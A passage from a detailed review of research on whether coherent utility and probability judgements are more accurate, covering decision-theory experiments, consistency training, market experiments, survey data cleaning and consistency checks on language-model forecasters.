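Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, designed questions in which these distortions cancel out. In one experiment, people imagined having one of two diseases and needing an operation before doctors could tell which. The usual operation would give them 5 more years of life with disease 1 and 6 with disease 2. A new operation would give them only 2 years with disease 1 but more than 6 with disease 2. Participants stated how many years with disease 2 would make the new operation as good as the usual one.

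Suppose a woman answers 11. The next question replaces the 6 with 11 and keeps the 5 and the 2, and she answers 17. If her weights for diseases 1 and 2 are s and t, then

t × [u(11) − u(6)] = s × [u(5) − u(2)]

t × [u(17) − u(11)] = s × [u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides are the same, so going from 6 years to 11 adds as much utility as going from 11 to 17. The weights cancel as long as they stay the same from question to question, so the researcher doesn't need to know them. Two more questions extend the sequence. If the utility of 6 years is set at 0 and that of her fourth answer at 1, her first three answers have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

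Wakker and Deneffe excluded 13 of their 54 participants, who gave incomplete answers, preferred fewer years, or could not name a duration long enough for the last question. The remaining 41 also answered certainty-equivalence questions, and 20 answered probability-equivalence questions about their own trade-off durations.

| Utility by the trade-off method | Average duration | Duration with the same utility by certainty equivalence | Utility of the trade-off duration by probability equivalence |
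|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 years | 10.1 years | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 years | 15.2 years | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 years | 21.4 years | 0.88 |

The utilities in each column rise steadily, but they differ between methods. Of the 20 people who answered all three kinds of question, 14 had higher utilities under probability equivalence than under the trade-off method at all three points. In a similar experiment about investments, the utilities from certainty equivalence and the trade-off method did not differ significantly, but those from probability equivalence were again higher.

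If prospect theory is right, the trade-off method gives the correct utilities, provided that people see the durations in the sequence as all gains or all losses. The experiment can't confirm this, because it only compares the methods with one another. In the trade-off method, each answer also becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects the rest of the sequence. McCord and de Neufville (1986) found the same weakness in conventional techniques in *Lottery Equivalents*. Wakker and Deneffe suggest checking the sequence by repeating it with numbers other than 5 and 2 for disease 1.

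Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, tested the method with money. The utilities it produced agreed with people's direct judgements of how strongly they preferred one amount to another. They also agreed with utilities calculated from certainty equivalents for gambles with a 1/3 chance of the better prize, a probability that people distort little on average. Utilities calculated from gambles with a 2/3 chance differed under expected utility theory, but allowing for distorted probabilities removed the difference.

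### Five methods in Murcia

Bleichrodt and his co-authors compared five other methods in a 2007 study. They paid 65 economics students in Murcia €36 each to attend five sessions, at least a week apart, and used one method in each session. The students valued two health states over 13, 24 and 38 years. The researchers excluded two students from the analysis of the milder state and 19 from that of the worse one, because their choices implied that they didn't always want to live longer.

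The table shows the median answers for 24 years in the milder state, which involved moderate pain and some difficulty walking. In every gamble, the alternative was immediate death. The utilities are calculated from the medians, assuming that every year of life counts equally. The last column uses Tversky and Kahneman's estimates.

| Question | Median answer | Expected utility theory | Prospect theory |
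|---|---|---|---|
| What chance of 24 healthy years is as good as 24 years in this state? | 68% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| How many years in this state are as good as that chance of 24 healthy years? | 27 years | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| That chance of how many healthy years is as good as 24 years in this state? | 28 years | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| What chance of 24 healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in this state? | 17% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
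| A 35% chance of how many healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in this state? | 11 years | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For example, the second answer means that 27 years in this state are as good as a 68 per cent chance of 24 healthy years, so each year in it is worth 0.68 × 24/27, or about 0.60, of a healthy year.

Every student gave higher answers for the milder state on the three methods where orderly answers required it. Yet under expected utility theory, the methods gave this state utilities ranging from 0.46 to 0.79. The two methods that compared one gamble with another agreed closely, but that agreement disappeared when the researchers allowed later years to count for less than earlier ones.

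Prospect theory brings four of the five methods much closer together but makes the fifth worse, moving it from 0.49 to 0.70. Bleichrodt and his co-authors therefore also estimated the distortions from the students' own answers. They compared ten pairs of methods for each of the six combinations of health state and duration. Of these 60 comparisons, 44 showed significant differences under expected utility theory and 15 under prospect theory with the new estimates.

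This improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen the estimates to minimise the disagreement between methods. They acknowledge that "There does not exist a gold standard for utility" and that reconciling the methods doesn't prove a theory correct. When they let the computer search a wider range of values, it sometimes produced extreme estimates that made the methods agree closely, but only by putting every utility close to zero, which would make life in either health state almost as bad as death. To prevent this, they restricted the range to values that were plausible given earlier studies.

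## Studies that removed inconsistencies from people's answers

Researchers have tried to remove inconsistencies from people's answers by correcting the answers with an algorithm, training people to notice contradictions, having them trade in a market where contradictions lose money, or discarding respondents who fail a consistency test. They judged the results by substitutes for accuracy, such as whether people preferred the corrected answers or whether two methods came to give the same answers.

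### Automatic repair

Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, had graduate students compare cars in pairs. Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, report that the 18 students used the Analytic Hierarchy Process. An algorithm removed the inconsistencies from their comparisons and produced a new ranking. In a questionnaire, most students said that their preferences were not better represented after the intransitivities were removed. Linares concluded that removing them may not be worth the effort.

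This is weak evidence, since a majority of 18 could be as few as ten, and "not better" doesn't mean worse. But there is a reason to expect the result. The Analytic Hierarchy Process combines all the comparisons, so it produces a ranking even from an intransitive table. If the weights are geometric means, least-squares repair doesn't change them. An algorithm that changes such a ranking must therefore count some answers more than others, without evidence about which ones the student would take back.

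### Training people to notice contradictions

Respondents can also do the repair themselves. Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, asked people how bad it would be to lose sight or hearing, and used three methods:

- On an analog scale, the person marks where blindness belongs on a line from no impairment (0) to being both blind and deaf (100).
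- In magnitude estimation, a kind of ratio judgement, she says how many times as bad the worse condition is.
- In a person trade-off, she says how many people cured of blindness would do as much good as 10 people cured of being both blind and deaf. If she says 25, blindness is 10/25, or 40 per cent, as bad.

In the first experiment, 20 people contradicted themselves in several ways. Their magnitude estimates made blindness in one eye 0.138 times as bad as total blindness, on average, and total blindness 0.174 times as bad as being blind and deaf. Multiplying these implies that blindness in one eye is 0.024 times as bad as being blind and deaf, but the direct comparison gave 0.106. On the analog scale, people's ratings conflicted with their judgments about differences. Nineteen of the 20 said that it is worse for a blind person to become deaf as well than for an unimpaired person to become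 blind. Blindness should then be less than halfway along the line, but 19 of the 20 put it at 50 or above.

In the second experiment, interviewers pointed out such contradictions to 22 people and asked them to make their numbers consistent if they could do so and still express their true opinions. Nearly everyone found this acceptable, though not everyone succeeded. Average ratio inconsistency, measured as the absolute value of a logarithm that is zero for perfect consistency, fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on the analog scale and from 1.06 to 0.46 for person trade-offs. The average disagreement between the two methods fell from 0.187 to 0.151, where 1 is the full length of the scale.

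The third experiment tested whether the training carried over to other questions. Sixty students answered questions about either paralysis or sensory loss, using both the analog scale and magnitude estimation. The experimenters then showed one group its contradictions on the scale, another its contradictions in magnitude estimation, and a third nothing. Everyone then answered questions about the other set of health conditions.

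| Average inconsistency | Scale, before | Scale, after | Ratios, before | Ratios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown contradictions on the scale | 0.257 | 0.108 | 0.488 | 0.357 |
| Shown contradictions in ratios | 0.188 | 0.153 | 0.520 | 0.143 |
| Shown nothing | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.477 | 0.604 |

Both trained groups improved on the method they had practised. They also improved, though less, on the other method compared with the untrained group (p = 0.03 for the two groups together), so they had learned something more general than how to amend a particular set of numbers.

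### Does agreement between methods show accuracy?

Baron and colleagues took the increased agreement as a sign of greater validity, by which they meant a closer match to the person's own internal scale, if she has one. But they also wrote, "Internal consistency does not imply validity, but inconsistency implies invalidity."

Agreement between methods has a similar limit. If two methods' values differ by some amount, their errors must add up to at least that amount. A disagreement of 0.187 therefore means the two methods are wrong by at least 0.094 on average, and a disagreement of 0.151 lowers this minimum to 0.076. The actual errors could be much larger both before and after the training, because two methods with identical errors will agree perfectly.

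The direction of the change is better evidence about accuracy. After the training, the average on the analog scale fell from 0.37 to 0.34, while the person trade-off averages stayed about the same. There was already reason to think the scale's values were too high. People's own comparisons of differences implied it, and in an earlier study people using the scale had rated a harmless cyst on the hand about a twelfth as bad as death. So the answers probably became more accurate, though not by much. The average for blindness fell only from 0.59 to 0.57, which is still above the halfway point.

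Ratio consistency doesn't seem to have caused this improvement. The only significant predictor of greater agreement between the two methods was the fall in the analog scale's average. People whose ratios became more consistent did not show a reliably larger gain in agreement. The researchers suspect that the questions about differences caused the gain, and those questions required people to make a new judgement instead of just adjusting earlier ones. The second experiment also had no group that answered twice without training, so some of the gain in agreement may have come from practice.

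Baron and colleagues trusted the analog scale least, although it was the most coherent method. Before any training, its ratio inconsistency averaged close to zero, while person trade-offs were clearly inconsistent. They suggest that the scale may achieve its consistency "at the expense of external validity". If they are right, a researcher who chose between the methods by ratio consistency would have chosen the wrong one.

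### Money pumps in the laboratory

The casino gamblers in the first section often chose the safer of two bets but set a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose a woman does this, pricing the risky bet at £5 and the safe one at £3. An experimenter can sell her the risky bet for £5, swap it for the safe one, which she prefers, and buy the safe bet back for £3. She is then £2 poorer and has neither bet.

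According to *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), participants in Chu and Chu's 1990 study, *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, had to make cycles of trades that lost them money if they contradicted themselves. They soon learned to give answers that no one could exploit, and they kept doing so when they faced new pairs of bets.

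In a follow-up by Todd Cherry and his co-authors, the lesson even carried over to hypothetical gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In another, explaining money pumps with made-up examples had much the same effect as real losses.

The woman in the example can escape the money pump by lowering her price for the risky bet to £3, raising her price for the safe one to £5, or changing her mind about which bet she prefers. Any of these stops the losses, so the money pump gives her no reason to choose the one that matches her real values. In the experiments by Cherry and his co-authors, people mainly lowered their prices for the risky bet. This was probably a move in the right direction, since other research had found that overpricing of risky bets accounts for a large proportion of reversals. But people also lowered their prices for other long shots outside the experiment's pairs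 of bets, and it is unclear whether they had recognised a bias or had just become wary of long shots.

### Do markets reveal values or shape them?

Money pumps are rare outside laboratories and confidence tricks. In ordinary markets, people lose from their mistakes less directly. A seller who asks too much for a bet misses a sale at a lower price she would have been glad to accept, and one who asks too little gets less than the bet is worth to her. If people learn from these mistakes, their prices should move towards their underlying values.

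Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, contrasted this idea with what they called shaping, the possibility that people simply move their prices towards those they have just seen. People usually demand more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it, and in several experiments this gap had narrowed over repeated auctions. Many of these auctions set the price at the second-highest bid or the second-lowest asking price, so buyers saw prices above most of their bids and sellers saw prices below most of their asking prices. If both groups moved towards the prices they saw, the gap would narrow even if no one had learned anything about what the goods were worth to them.

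In their 2007 experiment, the same three economists removed this bias by setting the price at the median. They had 175 students buy and sell two bets over six rounds of each auction. The risky bet gave a 19 per cent chance of £18, and the safe one an 81 per cent chance of £4. At the end, each student chose between the two bets.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between selling and buying prices, risky bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
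| Average gap between selling and buying prices, safe bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Students who chose the safe bet but set a higher selling price on the risky one | 49 | 42 |
| Students who did the opposite | 10 | 19 |
| Students who chose the safe bet but set a higher buying price on the risky one | 39 | 41 |
| Students who did the opposite | 10 | 12 |

The market removed much of the gap between buying and selling prices but almost none of the other inconsistency. By the last round, the gap was no longer statistically significant among the traders whose prices set the market price. These traders still valued the risky bet at £3.64 when buying and £3.83 when selling, although it was worth only £3.42 on average. Most people are risk-averse when choosing between gambles and would take a sure £3.42 over the bet. Loomes and colleagues therefore regard these prices as a sign that the bet was still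 overvalued, even though its buying and selling prices now nearly agreed.

In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) separated the two forces more fully. In one part of their experiment, 60 students owned a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of £9 and an 80 per cent chance of £2. They were not told that most people in their trading groups owned better lotteries, which kept the market price between £7 and £9. Most of them sold easily every time, and asking too much cost them nothing. Their average asking price still rose from £4.64 to £5.67 over eight rounds. In a control group where everyone owned the £9 lottery, it fell from £4.25 to £3.83.

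The researchers then moved the 60 students into groups where everyone had the same lottery, so that asking too much could lose them a sale. Their asking prices started to fall as soon as they heard they had joined a new group, before they had seen any price there. After eight more rounds the average was £4.60, almost the same as at the start. This suggests that people have at least a rough sense of what things are worth to them, and return to it when the pressure on their prices changes.

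Isoni and colleagues emphasise that prices remained higher than in the control group. But that difference was only just significant, and about half of the remaining 77-pence gap in asking prices existed from the start.

Another part of their experiment gives better evidence of lasting effects. Two groups of 102 students owned identical lotteries, with a 5 per cent chance of £50 and £1 otherwise. Before trading, they predicted the market price by picking from a list of ranges, and the lists for one group made high prices look normal. Market prices in the first round averaged £10.19 in that group and £6.90 in the other. After eight rounds they had fallen to £6.33 and £4.38. The computer didn't let anyone accept one price and refuse a higher one, so everyone's answers were consistent in this respect throughout.

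Isoni and colleagues suggest that a person may know only that her value lies within some range. A market can then move her price into that range, but it has no effect on a price already inside, which can still depend on an arbitrary cue. This would explain why trading narrowed the price gap between groups that had seen different cues but didn't close it.

Market experience can also make people's preferences consistent only temporarily. In the two experiments in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, a moderate number of rounds eliminated the usual preference reversals, but further rounds produced the opposite kind. People had been lowering their bids after bad outcomes, and they kept doing so. An experimenter who stopped after the usual reversals disappeared but before the opposite ones appeared would have seen coherent preferences and might have concluded that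 the market had revealed them.

### Dropping people who fail

Health economists often use choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between treatments or services that differ in features such as risk and benefit. Many include a test of rationality, and some researchers delete the answers of anyone who fails it. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, warn that deleting answers can remove valid preferences, make the sample unrepresentative and leave too little data for precise estimates. They accept that some answers are irrational, but argue that others only look that way to the researcher.

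Suppose a quarter of a sample fail a test. Of those who pass, 60 per cent choose a new kind of clinic over the old one, while those who fail are evenly split. Support is 57.5 per cent if the researcher keeps everyone and 60 per cent if she deletes the failures. The higher figure is right if the people who failed were guessing and would have agreed with the others had they paid attention, but the lower one is right if they understood the question and their preferences are evenly split. The choices are identical in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from the survey alone whether deletion made the estimate more accurate.

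*Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision‐Making* surveyed 4,745 Swiss adults about primary healthcare, and 26 per cent of them failed its consistency test. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis because they wanted the results to represent the Swiss population. Failure was more common among people with little education or low health literacy, who may have found the questions harder but may also want different things from a doctor. The estimates differed somewhat between those who passed and those who failed, but not enough to change the main conclusions.

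Deleting patients who failed a test would have been more drastic in a survey of 626 heart failure patients (Genie, Reed and Ozdemir, 2026, *Guidance or Misdirection?*). One practice question offered a choice between no device and two implanted devices that had risks but no benefits. More than half of the patients (340) chose a device. Genie and colleagues note that such tests are poor at identifying who has misunderstood, and that patients may choose a device because they would rather do something than nothing.

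A random half of these 340 patients saw a message pointing out that the device would not help them and could kill them. They could then answer again, and 71 per cent still chose a device. In six interviews before the survey, three people had made the same choice, and all three called it a mistake when an interviewer asked about it. A conversation may explain the problem better than a message on a screen, or people may find an odd choice harder to defend in person.

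The message also affected answers to later questions, in which the devices did have benefits. Patients who had seen it were more likely to refuse a device. The consistency of their choices (how well a single set of weights on benefits and risks could account for them) fell by 25 per cent, although the researchers had expected it to rise. Some patients may have taken the message more as a hint that devices were the wrong answer in general than as a correction of one answer.

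### When repair adds information

An algorithm can reduce random error by combining the answers it is given, but those answers alone can't reveal that a respondent misread a question or stands by an answer that looks wrong. A respondent who reviews her own answers can recognize either, so her revision may add new information. It adds less when more of the new answer came from the prompt.

Baron's interviewers told people what their third ratio should be if the first two were right. But they let people decide which numbers to change, and asked whether the new ones could still reflect their true opinions. Temesi's interviewer also named a number that would make the answers consistent. The heart failure survey included a criticism of one of the options, and in the auctions a price was announced. In each case, someone with no firm opinion could follow the hint and give answers that were more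 consistent, or at least closer to what the hint suggested.

The same doubt applies to studies in which people see the result of a formal method and then revise their own ranking. Cavallo and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which people ranked some options, worked through a formal analysis of them, and ranked them again. Eighty per cent changed their ranking, mostly in the direction of the analysis. They may have learned something from working through the problem, or they may have assumed that the analysis was more reliable than their own judgment. Outside checks are needed to find out whether people endorse their revisions later, and what they do when shown their own contradictory choices.

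Training also weakens the consistency check, because respondents no longer judge each ratio separately. Someone who has learned to multiply her first two ratios to get the third will always pass, however careless the first two were. Baron and colleagues say they don't know whether their training improved people's judgements when they can't do the check themselves. A researcher could find out by asking the third question on another day, when the respondent no longer remembers her first two answers.

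## Whether coherent probability judgements are more accurate

If a forecaster says there is a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, we can start checking her accuracy within a day. We can rarely check utilities this way, so researchers know much more about how coherence relates to accuracy in probability judgements. Coherent forecasters are often more accurate, but this seems to be mainly because the same abilities make them both coherent and accurate. Making a forecaster's answers coherent improves their accuracy only slightly, if at all.

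### The Brier score

Researchers who score language models' forecasts use a version of the Brier score that averages the squared errors instead of adding them up. Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 90, 70 and 20 per cent, and only the first happens. Her errors are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Their squares are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and her score is the average of these, 0.18. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25.

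### Looking for the costs of incoherence

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the literature for evidence that incoherence had harmed people. They found 107 articles on money pumps, but none described anyone being repeatedly exploited through intransitive choices. Only four of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, including Chu and Chu's, tested whether the reversals caused losses. In all four, the reversals or the losses soon shrank.

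The three psychologists also asked about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look, a study in which people placed incoherent bets with imaginary money. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm isn't evidence that incoherence is harmless, and few researchers had looked.

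They also give an example of a coherent belief that did great harm. Someone who gives a 99 per cent chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1 per cent chance that it does is coherent. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and delayed treatment, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result. Someone who gives a 99.9 per cent chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1 per cent chance that it doesn't is incoherent, but would have supported the treatment.

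### Economists and a cancer test

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, directly tested whether coherent probability judgements are more accurate. They surveyed 133 people, nearly all economists, at the American Economic Association's annual meeting. Each respondent estimated an American man's chances of ever being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. The published figures were 17.7 and 2.8 per cent.

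The interviewer then described men in their fifties who have no symptoms and take a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. About 5 per cent of them test positive, and 2.5 per cent have the cancer. The economists estimated what share of the men who test positive have cancer, and what share of the men with cancer test positive.

The share of men testing positive who have cancer is the number who both have cancer and test positive, divided by the number who test positive (5 per cent of men). The share of men with cancer who test positive is that same number divided by the number who have cancer (2.5 per cent of men). Because twice as many men test positive as have cancer, the first share must be half the second. The published estimates, 34 and 68 per cent, fit this rule, but so would 5 and 10 per cent.

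Berg and colleagues used this rule to measure consistency and the two lifetime estimates to measure accuracy. The correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.04, practically zero. The 24 people who followed the rule exactly were typically wrong about the lifetime risks by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 2.5 for the others. This difference could be due to chance, but the two least accurate people in the sample were among the 24.

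The survey is a demanding test of the link between coherence and accuracy, because the two measures draw on different knowledge. An economist can apply the rule correctly without having read about prostate cancer, or can have read widely about it and still get the arithmetic wrong.

### Better methods that contradict themselves

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that a better way of thinking can make someone more accurate but less coherent. One of his examples is judging which of two cities is larger. A popular shortcut, "take the best", checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether each city has an airport. It stops at the first clue that favours one city, so a single clue can outweigh any number of later ones. A natural improvement is to continue until one city is two clues ahead.

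| Clue, most reliable first | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Under the improved method, A beats B by three clues to one, B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A by winning the first two clues, so the judgements form a cycle. Take the best gives a transitive ranking, with C largest, then B, then A. But if A is the largest and C the smallest, as the last three clues suggest, the improved method gets two of the three pairs right and take the best gets none.

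Switching between methods can also cause contradictions. Suppose a man who buys cereal every week for his aunt thinks hard once about which brand she would prefer, relies on his memory for months, and then thinks hard again. If the favourite brand has become smaller and more expensive in the meantime, he may reverse his judgement even though nothing has changed since the previous week. If he instead used a quick rule based only on quality, his judgements would never contradict each other, but he would keep choosing the worse cereal.

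Thorstad argues that such tradeoffs are common, but his examples don't show how common. His examples are compatible with the accuracy-dominance theorems, which compare sets of beliefs, because he compares ways of forming beliefs. Even if repairing incoherent probabilities makes them more accurate, it doesn't follow that someone should have used a method that guarantees coherence from the start.

### Poker players

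*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) found a link between the two. The participants were 45 poker novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts from an online forum for professionals. One set of questions asked how often, in 1,000 deals of three cards, all three would share a suit, exactly two would, or none would. The correct answers are about 52, 551 and 398. The researchers measured incoherence by how far the sum of a person's three answers was from 1,000, and inaccuracy by how far each answer was from the correct one.

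Correct probabilities are always coherent, so comparing coherence and accuracy on the same answers could produce a correlation even if people were guessing. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared each person's coherence on one set of questions with their accuracy on another, which gave 30 correlations for each group. More coherence went with significantly more accuracy in 25 of the 30 correlations for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts. None was significantly negative.

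The experts were more coherent and more accurate than the others, but knowledge of poker doesn't seem to explain the link between coherence and accuracy. The link also appeared among novices, and adjusting for recent poker experience hardly changed it. People did as well on equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn, even if they thought the two tasks were different. Zhu and colleagues suspect that mental capacity or motivation makes some people both more coherent and more accurate. They note that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, also do well on standard tests of coherence.

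Their model of how this could work assumes that people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases. Someone who imagines N deals and sees the event in M of them answers (M + 1)/(N + 2), which pulls her estimate towards 50 per cent. If she imagines only one deal, she answers 1/3 or 2/3. Her average answer for an event with a true probability of 5 per cent is then 35 per cent, and her answers for three mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 133 per cent on average. With ten imagined deals, these figures fall to 12.5 and 108 per cent. Imagining more deals improves both accuracy and coherence, though neither causes the other.

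In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) describe the pull towards 50 per cent as trading coherence for accuracy. Without it, someone who imagined a single deal would call every event impossible or certain. For an event with a true probability of 30 per cent, the pull reduces the average squared error of that person's estimate from 0.21 to 0.04, but it also raises the average total for three exclusive outcomes from 100 to 133 per cent. This is the kind of tradeoff Thorstad describes, although coherent people are generally more accurate in this model.

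The model could also explain the result of the survey of economists. When Zhu and colleagues simulated that survey, the correlation was positive but only 0.09, and a study of that size had a 21 per cent chance of detecting it. Berg and colleagues had calculated a 97 per cent chance of detecting a link, but that calculation assumed a correlation of 1/3. The survey result is therefore evidence against a strong link between these two measures, but not against a weak one.

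However, the model assumes that everyone draws cases from the true probabilities. The woman in the desert, who gives rain a 90 per cent chance every day, is wrong about the weather, so imagining more days would make her more consistent without making her right. Zhu and colleagues accept that expertise could correct someone's underlying probabilities and so make them more accurate without making them more coherent.

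### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

If coherence is a sign of ability or care, someone who combines many people's forecasts could give more weight to the coherent ones. Fan and co-authors (2019) studied this approach using both direct probability judgements and ratio judgements.

Suppose Ann gives a candidate a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing, while Ben gives 85 and 35 per cent. The simple average of their figures for winning is 72.5 per cent. If Ann gets three times Ben's weight because her answers add up to 100 per cent, the average falls to about 66 per cent. The weighted average is an improvement if Ben was careless and Ann was not. But the same rule would give full weight to the woman in the desert, so it works best in a group whose errors are mostly random.

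### Consistency checks for language models

Researchers can study coherence on a much larger scale in language models, because they can ask a model thousands of related questions in separate conversations. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and all had known outcomes.

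The researchers applied ten consistency checks. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, as in a Dutch book. They then calculated the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. Lower numbers are better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

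| Check | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | Does 50% for everything pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Chance of both A and B fits the chances of each | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Same answer when the question is reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
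| Chance of A or B fits the chances of each | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to everything passes the check on A and not-A because 50 and 50 add to 100. It fails the conditional check in the first row because 50 per cent of 50 per cent is 25 per cent, not 50. Paleka and colleagues name three checks that this forecaster would pass, and by their rules it would also pass four of the other seven. The conditional checks may have been so informative partly because a forecaster can't pass them by hedging every answer.

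The researchers acknowledge that the correlations could arise simply because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. In their sample, errors on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. They left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25 to avoid exaggerating the link.

### Forcing forecasts to be consistent

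To test whether consistency itself improves accuracy, Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts its answers until they agree. If the model gives an event a 50 per cent chance and its opposite a 60 per cent chance, the system changes these to about 45 and 55. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the system used, but they did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other checks. These were preliminary tests on one model with only a few of the checks.

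This is consistent with the accuracy-dominance theorem, which guarantees an improvement only in the total score for all the related questions. In the example, the adjustment lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. But if it happens, the squared error on the original question rises from 0.25 to about 0.30, because the forecast moved from 50 to 45 per cent when the correct answer was 100. Someone interested only in the original event may therefore get a worse forecast.

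Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested several ways of reconciling forecasts on 1,587 questions. GPT-5.1 made the original forecasts with access to a search engine. For each question, the researchers generated about six related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 5 per cent instead of at least 1 per cent. They then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for the whole group and produce new forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and discouraged large changes.

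| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules about sums | Change in violations of rules about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, with no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
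| Trained model, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

Of the two methods that removed every inconsistency, moving to the nearest consistent forecasts slightly improved accuracy on the original questions, while asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts reduced it. The trained model was about equally accurate whether or not its training rewarded consistency. Without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the model was nearly as consistent as before but lost most of its gain in accuracy. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from the evidence in the reasoning and hardly at all from consistency itself.

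However, training for accuracy can make forecasts more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chandak and co-authors in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced its violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks. Perfect forecasts have to be coherent, so learning from outcomes would plausibly remove some contradictions.

### Newer models

The correlation between coherence and accuracy also appears in more recent models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, using 14 related questions for each of 100 cases. They measured incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit available per dollar bet against a model's answers. The rank correlation between incoherence and the Brier score (lower is more accurate) was 0.91. But the differences in accuracy were small. Guaranteed profits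 varied a hundredfold, from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models may also have learned about the actual returns in training, which would have affected their accuracy scores.

Coherence also depends heavily on how researchers ask questions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B almost disappeared. Adding a remark from the user, such as a gut feeling that the probability was about 70 per cent, could make the model's incoherence ten times worse. Random variation can't explain much of this incoherence, because 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions.

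Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar contrast in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of cases for nearly every model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10 per cent of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. A model with its earlier answers in context can make the next one fit them, much as Baron's trained respondents could calculate their third ratio from the first two.

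As models improve, simple checks may also stop distinguishing more accurate models from less accurate ones, because nearly every model will pass. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on whether, for example, they gave Bitcoin a lower chance of passing $220,000 than of passing $200,000, and most did very well.

### From forecasts to utilities

The ability and care that improve probability judgements probably improve judgements of value too. Someone who thinks hard about what each research paper achieved is likely to contradict herself less and to value the papers more accurately. Large inconsistencies are therefore a reason to doubt her valuations. But Zhu and colleagues caution that researchers still need to test the link between coherence and accuracy for other kinds of judgement, such as choices, which can be checked for transitivity.

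The strength of the link between coherence and accuracy is also hard to guess in advance. In Paleka and colleagues' study, the check on A and not-A correlated at 0.60 with the Brier score for one set of questions and at −0.36 for the other. They could calculate these correlations because they knew the outcomes. A researcher who checks whether ratios of value multiply correctly usually can't find out whether her check is as informative as the conditional check or as unreliable as the check on A and not-A.

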